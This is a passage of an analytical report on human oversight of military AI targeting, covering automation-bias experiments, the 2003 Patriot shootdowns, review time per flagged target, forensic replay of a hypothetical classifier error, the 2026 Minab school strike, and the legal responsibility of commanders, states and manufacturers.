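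*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze. A program proposed an exit and, in some versions, also highlighted a path to it. In hard mazes, people shown the path accepted fewer wrong answers, because following a path takes much less effort than solving the maze. The path made little difference in easy mazes.

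A path highlighted through a maze also lets the user fully check the answer, which is wrong if the path crosses a wall. A heat map over a lorry doesn't let the operator do this, because a highlighted launch tube may look the same as a highlighted drainpipe. Language model output that cites report 5 as describing a second fence is closer to the maze, because the officer can open the report and check.

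### Automation bias in a military task

All of those participants were civilians doing civilian tasks. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 civilian adults on a military task in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own forces or the enemy. They then usually received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether its source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

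People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. This rose to 25% for people with some background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a move from aversion to overconfidence and then to better judgement. The switching rate alone is not enough to show that, because it includes changes to both right and wrong answers. Their more direct evidence comes from participants who had done badly during practice. In cases where the advice could have made a difference, the accuracy of this group's final answers rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased.

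In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier sample. The researchers describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, although cadets are future officers with little operational experience.

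Wrong AI advice led cadets to change their answers in 3.9% of the easier trials and civilians in 9.0%, though those percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers' statistical model gives 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The gap may understate how much more easily wrong advice swayed civilians, because they probably had fewer right answers to abandon. During practice, cadets had identified 77% of aircraft correctly and civilians 52%, which was barely better than guessing.

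Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that the cadets' training had not reduced algorithm aversion. That conclusion is doubtful because they count anyone who did not change their answer as having rejected the advice. The 236 cadets each had five easier trials, and four of the nine conditions gave AI advice, so about 524 trials should have included it. They analysed 516, which suggests they counted cadets who answered "enemy", were correctly told "enemy", and had no reason to change their answer.

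Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested, but the description made almost no difference to civilians. An army wants trained operators to respond as the cadets did, provided the description is true. In the experiment, however, advice from "tested" sources was wrong as often as any other advice. An exaggerated test record could therefore mislead trained people more than untrained ones.

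Neither experiment tested explanations, and in both, participants answered before they saw the advice. An operator of the launcher classifier usually sees the box first and so has less chance to form an independent view. The experiments also could not measure errors of omission, such as failing to notice the 10 launchers that the classifier never flagged.

### The Patriot cases of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at threats. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, in which an automated aid made an error and established practice was to favour the automated settings.

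In the first case, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found that the Patriot software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. Engineers had written broad criteria to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew also sent the aircraft a coded radio query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado didn't reply, probably because its equipment was faulty.

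The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poorer picture of the surrounding air traffic than they should have had. They had about a minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it covered generic threats rather than false alarms. According to the board, if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

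On 2 April, a Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in the war. It found that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It called for more operator involvement, with changes to software, displays and training.

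The Tornado case shows the limits of explanations. Patriot applied written criteria, so an engineer could have explained exactly why it classified the Tornado as a missile. Displaying those criteria might have helped, but only if the crew had known that a friendly aircraft coming in to land could meet them. The crew needed practice with false alarms and a view of the local air traffic.

Operators can also reject a correct output. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

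### Twenty seconds per flag

An operator who spends 20 seconds on each flag and doesn't pause can check 180 an hour. Checking all 288 of the launcher classifier's flags would take 96 minutes, and checking only the 140 highest-confidence flags would take about 47.

An operator with 20 seconds might use three to find the vehicle, ten to look for a launch tube and for people nearby, four to compare a second picture already on the screen, and three to record a decision. That leaves no time to request another picture or radio a patrol. Looking at a heat map for five seconds would halve the time for checking the vehicle and its surroundings.

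An Israeli officer described spending 20 seconds on each target, according to *+972 Magazine*'s 2024 article on Lavender. Tech Policy Press' *The Problem with AI in War Is Much Bigger Than Anthropic's Fight* repeats the charge that people approved targets in seconds and sometimes checked only that the target was male. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, think the early accounts of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. Whichever account is right, 20 seconds is too short to go through the phone records and contacts behind a threat score.

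American officials present speed as the main benefit of military AI. The Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), told a House committee that two of the department's systems had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in a few weeks of the war with Iran and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". The American commander in that war, Admiral Brad Cooper, promised that humans would always make the final decisions, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Both statements can be true, but neither indicates how long a person had to check each target.

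Reviewing 13,000 targets for 20 seconds each would take one person about 72 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take 2,167 hours, which 20 reviewers could finish in about fourteen eight-hour shifts. The real workload would be larger, since people also have to review proposals they reject. Still, adding reviewers could largely solve the shortage of time for fixed targets that will be there tomorrow, though not for a Patriot crew with a missile a minute away.

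On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were probably speaking at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body. The hearing notice lists speakers from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, and puts the *+972* article on the record. Human Rights Watch had already warned in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks that June, that speed and scale can defeat precautions for civilians.

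These warnings come from critics and do not measure how often operators miss errors. The arithmetic supports them, but more time alone may not be enough to catch errors. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) stresses that errors also come from outdated or badly maintained data. Having ten minutes instead of 20 seconds will not help an operator who checks a proposed target against the same six-year-old report that produced it.

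*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds might prevent a reflexive click, but it would still allow 720 approvals an hour. In the aircraft experiments, people had more than five seconds to compare three features of a single drawing.

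### Can people learn to handle an opaque system?

Nathan Wood, who doubts the value of explanations in combat, argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) that people should think of themselves as handlers of opaque systems, like animal handlers, instead of users. Long training teaches a dog handler what the dog does well, when it becomes unreliable and when to hold it back. The handler also remains responsible for what happens. Wood thinks lists of dos and don'ts are not enough because decisions in war are too fast and too serious.

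Wood separates trust in a system's performance from moral trust, following work by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, and does not want handlers simply to trust the system more. A weapon might hit vehicles very reliably without factoring in the civilians beside them. A good handler would rely on it to find a vehicle but not to decide whether to strike.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) supports the proposal, arguing that experienced people notice relevant facts that no rule book lists. In its example, an opaque system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a guard who reviews the video sees that there is no weapon. The review works because the guard can see whether the person is armed. The paper also treats judgement as a finite resource, which is a good reason not to make operators review 180 flags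 an hour.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that experience produces good intuition only in a regular environment with enough feedback to learn its patterns. A dog handler has both, and in training learns at once whether the dog found the explosive or missed it. An operator of the launcher classifier may never learn whether a flag they rejected marked a real launcher.

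Operators may finish training without ever seeing a rare failure. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags a certain kind of lorry once in every 5,000 flags, and an operator sees 2,000 flags during training and is told the right answer after each. The chance that the operator goes to war without having seen this error is (1 − 1/5,000)^2,000, or about 67%. Trainers can add such cases, but only the ones that somebody has already found.

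One advantage of software over dogs is that every copy of the same version makes the same errors on the same pictures. Once one unit discovers a failure, every other unit can practise with it the next day, whereas a handler's knowledge of one dog is much less useful to the handler of another.

Updates remove much of that advantage. Suppose version 12 of the classifier mislabels 200 of 10,000 test vehicles and version 13 mislabels only 150. Engineers may have fixed 120 old errors and introduced 70 new ones. The new version makes fewer errors, but an operator used to version 12 will doubt 120 labels that are right and trust 70 that are wrong. Bansal and colleagues showed in earlier work (2019) that an update can make a program more accurate and still make the people who use it perform worse.

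Wood and Rebera acknowledge that engineers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version. The comparison with dog handlers is weakest here, because a dog does not change so suddenly. An army could run both versions on the same recorded pictures, show operators the cases where the labels changed, and delay the update until they have practised on those cases. If it cannot delay the update, it should treat its experienced operators as beginners on the new version.

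The proposal therefore suits a system that stays the same for a long time, fails often enough for people to learn the pattern, and gives quick feedback. It might suit a camera that confuses trees with people, but it would not suit Lavender, because operators could not reliably learn from training or operations which threat scores were wrong.

### Designing the display and the crew's work

When there is time, the operator should judge the picture before seeing the machine's label. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ways of making people think before they accepted advice on reducing the carbohydrates in a meal. Some of the 199 participants had to decide first, some had to wait for the advice, and some had to request it. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that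 reduced this error most, so an army that chose its display by a satisfaction survey could easily choose a less effective one.

An operator can't examine all 10,000 vehicles without help. The program could instead show a mix of flagged and unflagged vehicles without labels, record the operator's answer, and then reveal the label. Including some unflagged vehicles could help the operator catch launchers the program missed.

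As with the review queue, a check should use evidence that the system did not have. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that a bill Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced in the House in July 2026 would have commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI. Similarly, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective measures against automation bias encourage people to verify outputs independently.

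Crews also need to see errors regularly. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Instructors can expose crews to errors without making the classifier worse. They can insert recorded pictures with known wrong labels into practice sessions, including false alarms like the one that misled the Patriot crew, and tell operators the correct answer straight away.

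An explanation is worth showing if it points the operator to something they can check quickly, such as the sentence in report 5 or a second picture of the launch tube. The evidence does not support putting a heat map or a fluent rationale beside every output to improve operators' decisions. Meeting the American directive's requirement for "transparent feedback on system status" is not enough either, since an operator can know exactly what the system is doing and still accept a wrong label. A confidence score is worth showing only with its measured accuracy in similar conditions, because trained people are likely to act on it.

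An army can test any of these choices on its own operators. Suppose they accept 30% of wrong flags without an explanation, and the army wants to know whether an explanation reduces this to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it would need about 290 judgements of wrong flags with an explanation and 290 without, and more if each operator's judgements resemble one another. It should collect a similar number of judgements of right flags, since operators could also reach 20% by rejecting more flags of both kinds.

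## Finding the cause after a failure

Suppose the launcher classifier flags a bus as a missile launcher. An operator accepts the flag after 20 seconds, a commander orders a strike, and eleven passengers die. An investigator has to work out whether the fault lay in the camera, the data, the network, the settings, the display or somebody's decision, and usually it lies in more than one.

If the unit kept the right records, an investigator can run a copy of the classifier and reproduce exactly how it processed the picture that morning. Most inquiries into human error lack this advantage, because an operator who now knows that the vehicle was a bus can't judge the picture again without that knowledge.

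### The procedure

1. The investigator preserves the records. This means stopping automatic updates and deletions, copying the software with its settings, and moving the originals out of the unit's hands.
2. The investigator rebuilds the sequence of events from the drone's log, the classifier's log, the radio traffic and the record of approvals.
3. The investigator reruns the classifier on the original picture and checks that it gives the original output.
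4. The investigator changes one factor at a time and reruns the classifier after each change.
5. For each factor, the investigator states whether the strike would probably have gone ahead without it, and assigns the causes accordingly.

Evidence has to be preserved quickly because normal operation destroys it. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the event. Software that updates itself overnight can erase the faulty version in the same way.

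Rebuilding the sequence of events is hard because the clocks on different machines disagree. Suppose the drone stamps the picture 06:14:30 and the operator's computer stamps the approval 06:14:10. The operator appears to have approved the target before the picture existed. But if the drone's clock was 40 seconds fast and the computer's was right, the drone took the picture at 06:13:50 and the operator approved the target 20 seconds later.

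### What the system has to record

Traceability depends on decisions that engineers make long before anything goes wrong. For the launcher classifier, the minimum is roughly this:

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The raw picture, as the classifier received it | Whether the error happens again |
| The versions of the network and of the software that prepares pictures for it | Whether an update introduced the error |
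| Thresholds and other settings, and who changed them | Whether the flag would have appeared under the usual settings |
| The confidence score, and the scores behind it | How close the classifier came to the other label |
| A recording of the operator's screen | What the operator could have noticed |
| The time of every step | How long anyone had to check |
| Later updates to the software and its databases | What has changed since the strike |

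If the system also draws on a database, the unit has to keep a copy of each entry as it stood on the day of the failure, with its source and date. Otherwise a clerk may later correct the faulty entry and unintentionally destroy the evidence.

Lack of storage is rarely a good excuse for not keeping pictures. Ten thousand pictures of 20 megabytes each take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a small portable drive. Transmission is a problem, though. Over a link that carries one megabit a second, a single raw picture takes 160 seconds to send, so the drone may send a compressed copy and keep the original on board. A munition that dives at its target destroys its own memory, but it could at least transmit a compressed final picture, the scores and the version number before impact.

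Airliners carry a flight data recorder, which keeps at least the last 25 hours of measurements and control movements in a casing that can withstand a crash and a fire. After an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, searchers recovered its recorders from the seabed almost two years later. The data showed that the speed readings had become unreliable, the autopilot had disconnected, and a pilot had then pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. But the recorder had not stored the speed displayed to the pilot who was flying, and French investigators recommended cameras that film the instrument panel. This is a good reason to record the operator's screen as well as the classifier's output.

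### Why a rerun may give a different answer

The investigator reruns the classifier, and it labels the bus "other". The log may still be correct. The most common explanation for the mismatch is that the rerun used a different input. The unit may have archived a compressed copy, or a newer program may shrink the picture slightly differently before passing it to the network. The classifier may also have used earlier frames of the video, in which case a single picture isn't the whole input.

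Computer arithmetic can cause small differences too. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 1 if the computer subtracts first, but 0 if it adds the 1 first, because the format rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. Two graphics chips may add the same numbers in different orders and produce slightly different scores. This matters mostly when a score is very close to the threshold.

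With a language model, as in the warehouse case, the investigator has to rerun it many times and report how often the disputed answer recurs. Any system that queries a live database will use the current entries when rerun, unless someone kept the old ones.

If the rerun still doesn't match after the investigator has restored the input, software and hardware, the results of the remaining steps are less reliable because they come from a system that is only similar to the one that failed.

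### Replaying the bus

Suppose the rerun does match. The bus had a long roll of carpet on its roof. Engineers had replaced version 12 of the network with version 13 two days earlier, and the night before the strike a supervisor had lowered the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85. These are invented results for one change at a time:

| Change | Confidence in "launcher" | Does the flag reach the operator's main screen? |
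|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | Yes |
| Next frame, two seconds later | 0.86 | Yes |
| Dry road instead of wet | 0.87 | Yes |
| Version 12 instead of 13 | 0.91 | Yes |
| Threshold of 0.90 instead of 0.85 | 0.88 | No |
| Carpet removed | 0.12 | No |
| Equally large patch of bodywork repainted | 0.87 | Yes |

The carpet and the lower threshold each made the difference, while the momentary blur and the wet road were not causes. The repainted bodywork is a control, which shows that the score does not drop sharply every time someone edits the picture. A better control would be to hire a similar bus and photograph it with and without the carpet.

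Changing one factor at a time can still mislead. The table shows that the old threshold would have kept the bus off the main screen with version 13, but version 12 gave the bus 0.91, which passes the old threshold too. Five factors with two settings each give only 32 combinations, so the investigator may as well run them all.

An investigator can't rerun the operator's decision, but can show the recorded screen to 30 other operators, mixed in with other cases, and give each of them 20 seconds to decide. If 24 of them accept the flag, it would be hard to call the original decision careless. If the display had cropped the picture tightly around the vehicle, the investigator can also show another 30 operators the whole scene, including people queuing at a bus stop. If only 6 of them accept the flag, the cropped display was also a cause.

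Investigators would therefore conclude that the camera worked and that the failure had three causes: the network confuses rolled carpet with launch tubes, a setting let a doubtful flag through, and the display hid the bus stop. The supervisor's decision the night before is the human decision that most needs examining, and the log should show who made it and whether anyone measured its effect.

### What replay leaves open

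Replay shows that the carpet mattered, but not why. The network might respond to any long cylinder, to the shadow it casts, or only to a cylinder with a row of wheels beneath it. A saliency map might help investigators decide where to look, but it would not show which of these explanations is correct.

To test whether a load on the roof makes the classifier flag a bus, the investigator could photograph buses with empty roofs and buses carrying ladders, pipes and rolled tents, then run the images through the classifier. If it flags 170 of 200 loaded buses and 4 of 200 empty ones, the army can warn every unit that afternoon, even though nobody has explained how the network works. The army would still have no warning about loads that nobody thought to photograph.

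To find the cause, someone has to study the network or its training data. Perhaps every training picture with a long cylinder on top of a vehicle had the label "launcher". Engineers could add correctly labelled pictures of loaded buses, retrain the network, and test it on buses it has never processed. If the error disappears, the gap in the data was probably part of the cause.

### The school in Minab

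On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). Other counts are higher.

The evidence that the missile was American is strong. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Shalev also reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, conceded on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The UN mission also found the United States responsible, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. A State Department official told CNN that the Trump administration did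 not find the mission's report credible (Yeung, 2026, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*).

The mission also concluded that the school building itself was the target, not an accidental casualty of an attack on the military site next door, according to Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*. Investigators would therefore focus on the target list rather than the missile's guidance. The strike could still have been a mistake, because people can deliberately aim at a building they believe is something else.

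Most of what is known about the reason for that mistake comes from unnamed sources, who largely agree. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reports that within a week of the strike, evidence pointed to outdated intelligence about the site, which the military believed to be a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Senator Tim Kaine's letter to the defense secretary (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026) refers to preselected target lists and to reports that an analyst had questioned the assessment of the building as early as 2019. CNN also reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was severely out of date, and that two sources gave "expediency" as the reason.

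If that account is right, the records contained a warning that people overrode, and finding the problem would not have required a method for explaining a network.

### Did AI choose the target?

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Maven Smart System helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons for the campaign. The officials were describing thousands of targets, so their account does not establish how this one got on the list.

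*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in March that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans. The most specific claim implicating AI came from Bloomberg in October, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

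These accounts contradict each other less than the headlines suggest. People could have left a false label in a database, and Maven could have passed it on with a recommendation attached. If staff then checked the site less carefully because Maven had recommended it, that would be automation bias, even though no network had mistaken a school for a naval base. But this reconstruction relies on anonymous sources. AI's role in selecting the school has been reported but not established, and there is no public evidence that an AI model misidentified the building.

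The Pentagon's inquiry could settle much of this, but by 23 October the Pentagon had neither published the findings nor announced a date for doing so. A US official told CNN that an outside officer's findings reached Central Command in April. On 19 May Cooper said the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July CNN reported that nobody had ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. The official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay came from having to examine failures going back years. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior officials planned to hold the findings until after the midterm elections.

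### Records that would settle it

A handful of records would answer most of the question about Maven:

- The full history of the school's database entry would show who classified the building as military, when anyone last checked it, and what became of the analyst's concern.
- Dated copies of the target lists would show whether the school was already on one before Maven processed it. If it was, Maven did not originate the target, though it may have moved it up the list.
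- Maven's log for the site would show whether a model analysed pictures of the building or the software simply repeated the database label.
- Recordings of the approvers' screens would show whether the warning about old intelligence was visible, and the approval times would show how long they had to act on it.

Investigators could then replay the case by running the 28 February version of Maven on the original data, then running it again with only the school's entry corrected. If the school drops out of the recommendations, the stale label was decisive. If it stays, the recommendation came from something else in the system's data or analysis.

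This requires a preserved copy of the old system, because procedures have since changed and today's system, with more checks, would be a poor guide to what the old one did. Central Command has tightened its targeting checks and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and flag contradictions for a person to review.

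### What outsiders can find out

The UN mission analysed satellite images, video and photographs and interviewed dozens of people. Such evidence lets outsiders work out what kind of missile hit a building and what the building was, but not what was on a target list. According to Shalev, the mission wrote to Washington three times without a reply. Yeung reports that Iran refused the mission unhindered access and answered only about a quarter of its requests for information.

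Secrecy also limits what people inside the government can learn. CNN's sources said Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with those involved in the strike so that only a handful of officers could read them, although the interviews might have helped other commanders avoid the same mistake. In a July letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators were still asking for the "complete and unredacted investigation".

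There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A target file can expose a source or a satellite's capabilities, and witnesses may talk more freely in confidence. To protect witnesses' confidentiality after serious crashes, the US Air Force runs a safety investigation with confidential interviews and a separate inquiry that produces a public report. There is no obvious reason a similar arrangement couldn't work for targeting errors.

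Commercial ownership can also make it harder to find the cause. Palantir makes Maven, and a military system may also contain models from other suppliers. A supplier may treat its weights, training data and internal logs as trade secrets, and its engineers may be the only people who can interpret them. Even a military investigator may have no right to a copy of the version that was running when the failure happened, unless the contract grants one. Aviation has partly solved this problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board lets manufacturers take part in crash investigations because it needs their expertise, but it runs the investigation and writes the findings itself. An army could write the same terms into its contracts, along with a requirement to keep every fielded version.

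An investigator with a security clearance would not have to publish the software or the target list. An enemy would learn very little from the date the school was added to that list, but the date would show whether the building was a target before Maven recommended it.

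## What courts need to decide who is responsible

The investigators traced the strike on the bus to three causes: the network confuses rolled carpet with launch tubes, the threshold had been lowered, and the display hid the bus stop. A court still has to decide which person, state or company is responsible for the eleven deaths, and it has little precedent to draw on. Bo (2025) notes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that no prosecutor had yet brought a war crimes case over an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

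### War crimes by individuals

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals under the Rome Statute. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. According to Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". A commander who thinks a vehicle is probably a launcher but could be a bus knows only that civilian deaths *may* occur.

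Recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk. A related idea from continental law, *dolus eventualis*, covers a person who foresees a possible harm and accepts it. In 2007 an ICC pre-trial chamber held that Article 30 includes dolus eventualis, but later chambers disagreed. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) cites the Katanga case, in which the judges declined to convict on the basis of foreseen risk. The Case Matrix Network suggests that the "ordinary course of events" wording could cover many of the same situations, so the dispute may matter less in practice.

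Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully" instead, and courts have interpreted it to include recklessness, according to *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, 2022). A national court that applies the protocol could therefore convict a commander whom the ICC would acquit on the same evidence.

Bo identifies two further difficulties. The first is that someone who supervises an autonomous weapon may do wrong by failing to stop it, but the war crimes provisions describe actions, such as launching an attack. Most national legal systems punish an omission as an act if the person had a duty to act, but the drafters of the Rome Statute deleted a provision on omissions, and scholars disagree about what the deletion implies. The second is that there is no separate crime of attacking without distinguishing civilians from military targets. International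 judges have treated such attacks as attacks directed against civilians, but that description fits awkwardly when everyone involved thought they were aiming at a launcher.

The requirement of intent has determined the outcome of cases that did not involve AI. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its personnel but brought no war crimes charges because it concluded that nobody had intentionally attacked a hospital.

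To prove intent and knowledge in the bus case, prosecutors would need the reports the accused had read, the picture on the screen and any complaints from operators. Judges can infer knowledge from this evidence without knowing which weights produced the label.

### Commanders and their subordinates

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders responsible for some crimes they did not order. In its decision on the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, the ICC (2009) said prosecutors must show that the commander had effective control over the forces, that the crimes resulted from a failure to exercise that control properly, and that the commander "knew or should have known" about the crimes and failed to take the necessary measures.

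Command responsibility may not cover the failures of opaque weapons, even though its "should have known" standard is much easier to meet than Article 30. It applies to crimes committed by subordinates, and a classifier is not a subordinate who can commit one. Rethinking SLIC warns that without an underlying crime, the commander may have nothing to answer for. If the operator honestly believed that the bus was a launcher, the operator probably committed no war crime, so the commander would not be liable under Article 28 either.

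The article would apply if, for example, operators under the commander had noticed that the objects flagged near the bus station were usually buses, but kept approving them to meet a daily quota. If the commander had ignored the problem, a court could use the operators' messages, the quota order and the approval times as evidence to convict.

### States

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. The claimant has to show that the conduct was the state's and that it broke an international obligation. The first is usually easy to show, because Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do.

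The second part is harder because lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the rule of distinction when its soldiers make an honest and reasonable mistake about a target. If such a mistake is a breach, the state owes compensation for the bus however carefully it tested the classifier. If not, judges have to decide whether relying on the classifier was reasonable, and the measured error rates become central to that decision.

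A claimant also needs a court, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran sued the United States there after the cruiser Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability.

Secrecy doesn't always defeat such a claim. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, Britain could not prove directly who had laid the mines that its warships struck in Albanian waters, or what Albania knew about them. The ICJ allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania had exclusive control of the territory. A state that holds the only copy of a classifier's logs is in a similar position to Albania, although no court has yet extended the principle to such logs.

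### Suing the army or the manufacturer

In the United States, relatives of the Vincennes victims also sued the government and companies that had worked on the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court rejected all the claims in 1992. American law lets people sue the government for many kinds of negligence but excludes claims arising from combat in wartime, and the court protected the companies for similar reasons. It therefore never had to decide whether Aegis was defective. Suing in another country's courts rarely helps, because the ICJ confirmed in 2012 that states are immune there from claims over what their armed forces did during a conflict.

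Manufacturers have a second defence in the United States. Under a Supreme Court decision of 1988, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a supplier is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

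A deep network makes the first condition hard to apply because officials can approve an error rate, a list of training sites and a test plan, but not the meaning of millions of weights. If the contract said only "detect missile launchers", the supplier made nearly all the design choices and has a weaker claim to protection. The third condition depends on what the supplier knew, so an email in which its engineers discussed the network wrongly flagging loaded buses would damage this defence more than any analysis of the network.

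### The bus in three versions

Suppose the evidence about the bus differed in one respect at a time:

| What happened | Evidence that decides it | Charge at the ICC | Charge where recklessness is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commander had read that only 31% of flags were right | The dated report and the orders on checking flags | Doubtful for one strike, stronger if the order was to attack every flag | Strong if nobody checked |
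| Someone had switched off the warnings | The settings log, the reason given, and a replay with warnings on | Weak without proof that this person knew what would follow | Possible |
| No test had shown this kind of failure | The test plan and earlier error reports | Fails | Very weak |

In the first version, the commander knew that 69% of flags were wrong, so an attack on any one flagged vehicle was likely, but not certain, to hit something other than a launcher. But if the order was to attack all 288 flags without checking, the commander could expect about 198 attacks on something other than a launcher. It was then practically certain that many of these attacks would hit civilian vehicles, even though nobody knew which ones.

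This argument needs a limit. A general who orders 10,000 strikes with excellent intelligence also knows that some will hit the wrong target, and few people would call that a war crime. A court would have to consider how high the error rate was and how easily the commander could have reduced it. The defence would reply that an operator checked every flag. If operators did as well as those without explanations in the earlier invented trial, the commander would have expected only about one attack in four to be wrong. Prosecutors should therefore find out whether the commander had seen the error rate that remained after review, and whether the order left operators enough time to review the flags.

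In the second version, suppose the software normally put a banner on any picture unlike its training pictures, and a supervisor had disabled it. The court can identify the supervisor from the log and use a replay to establish whether the banner would have appeared on the picture of the bus. It also needs to know how well the banner distinguished wrong flags from correct ones. If the banner would have marked 200 of the 288 flags, and 138 of those were wrong, it would have been useless, because 69% of all flags were wrong. Disabling it to clear the screen would then be defensible. If it would have marked 100 flags, 95 of them wrong, disabling it was reckless unless the supervisor had no way of knowing how good it was.

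A supervisor may also have turned the warnings off to avoid learning something inconvenient. Article 30 fits this case badly because it requires actual awareness. American military law has a lesser charge, dereliction of duty, which covers negligence and doesn't require proof that anyone intended to hit civilians.

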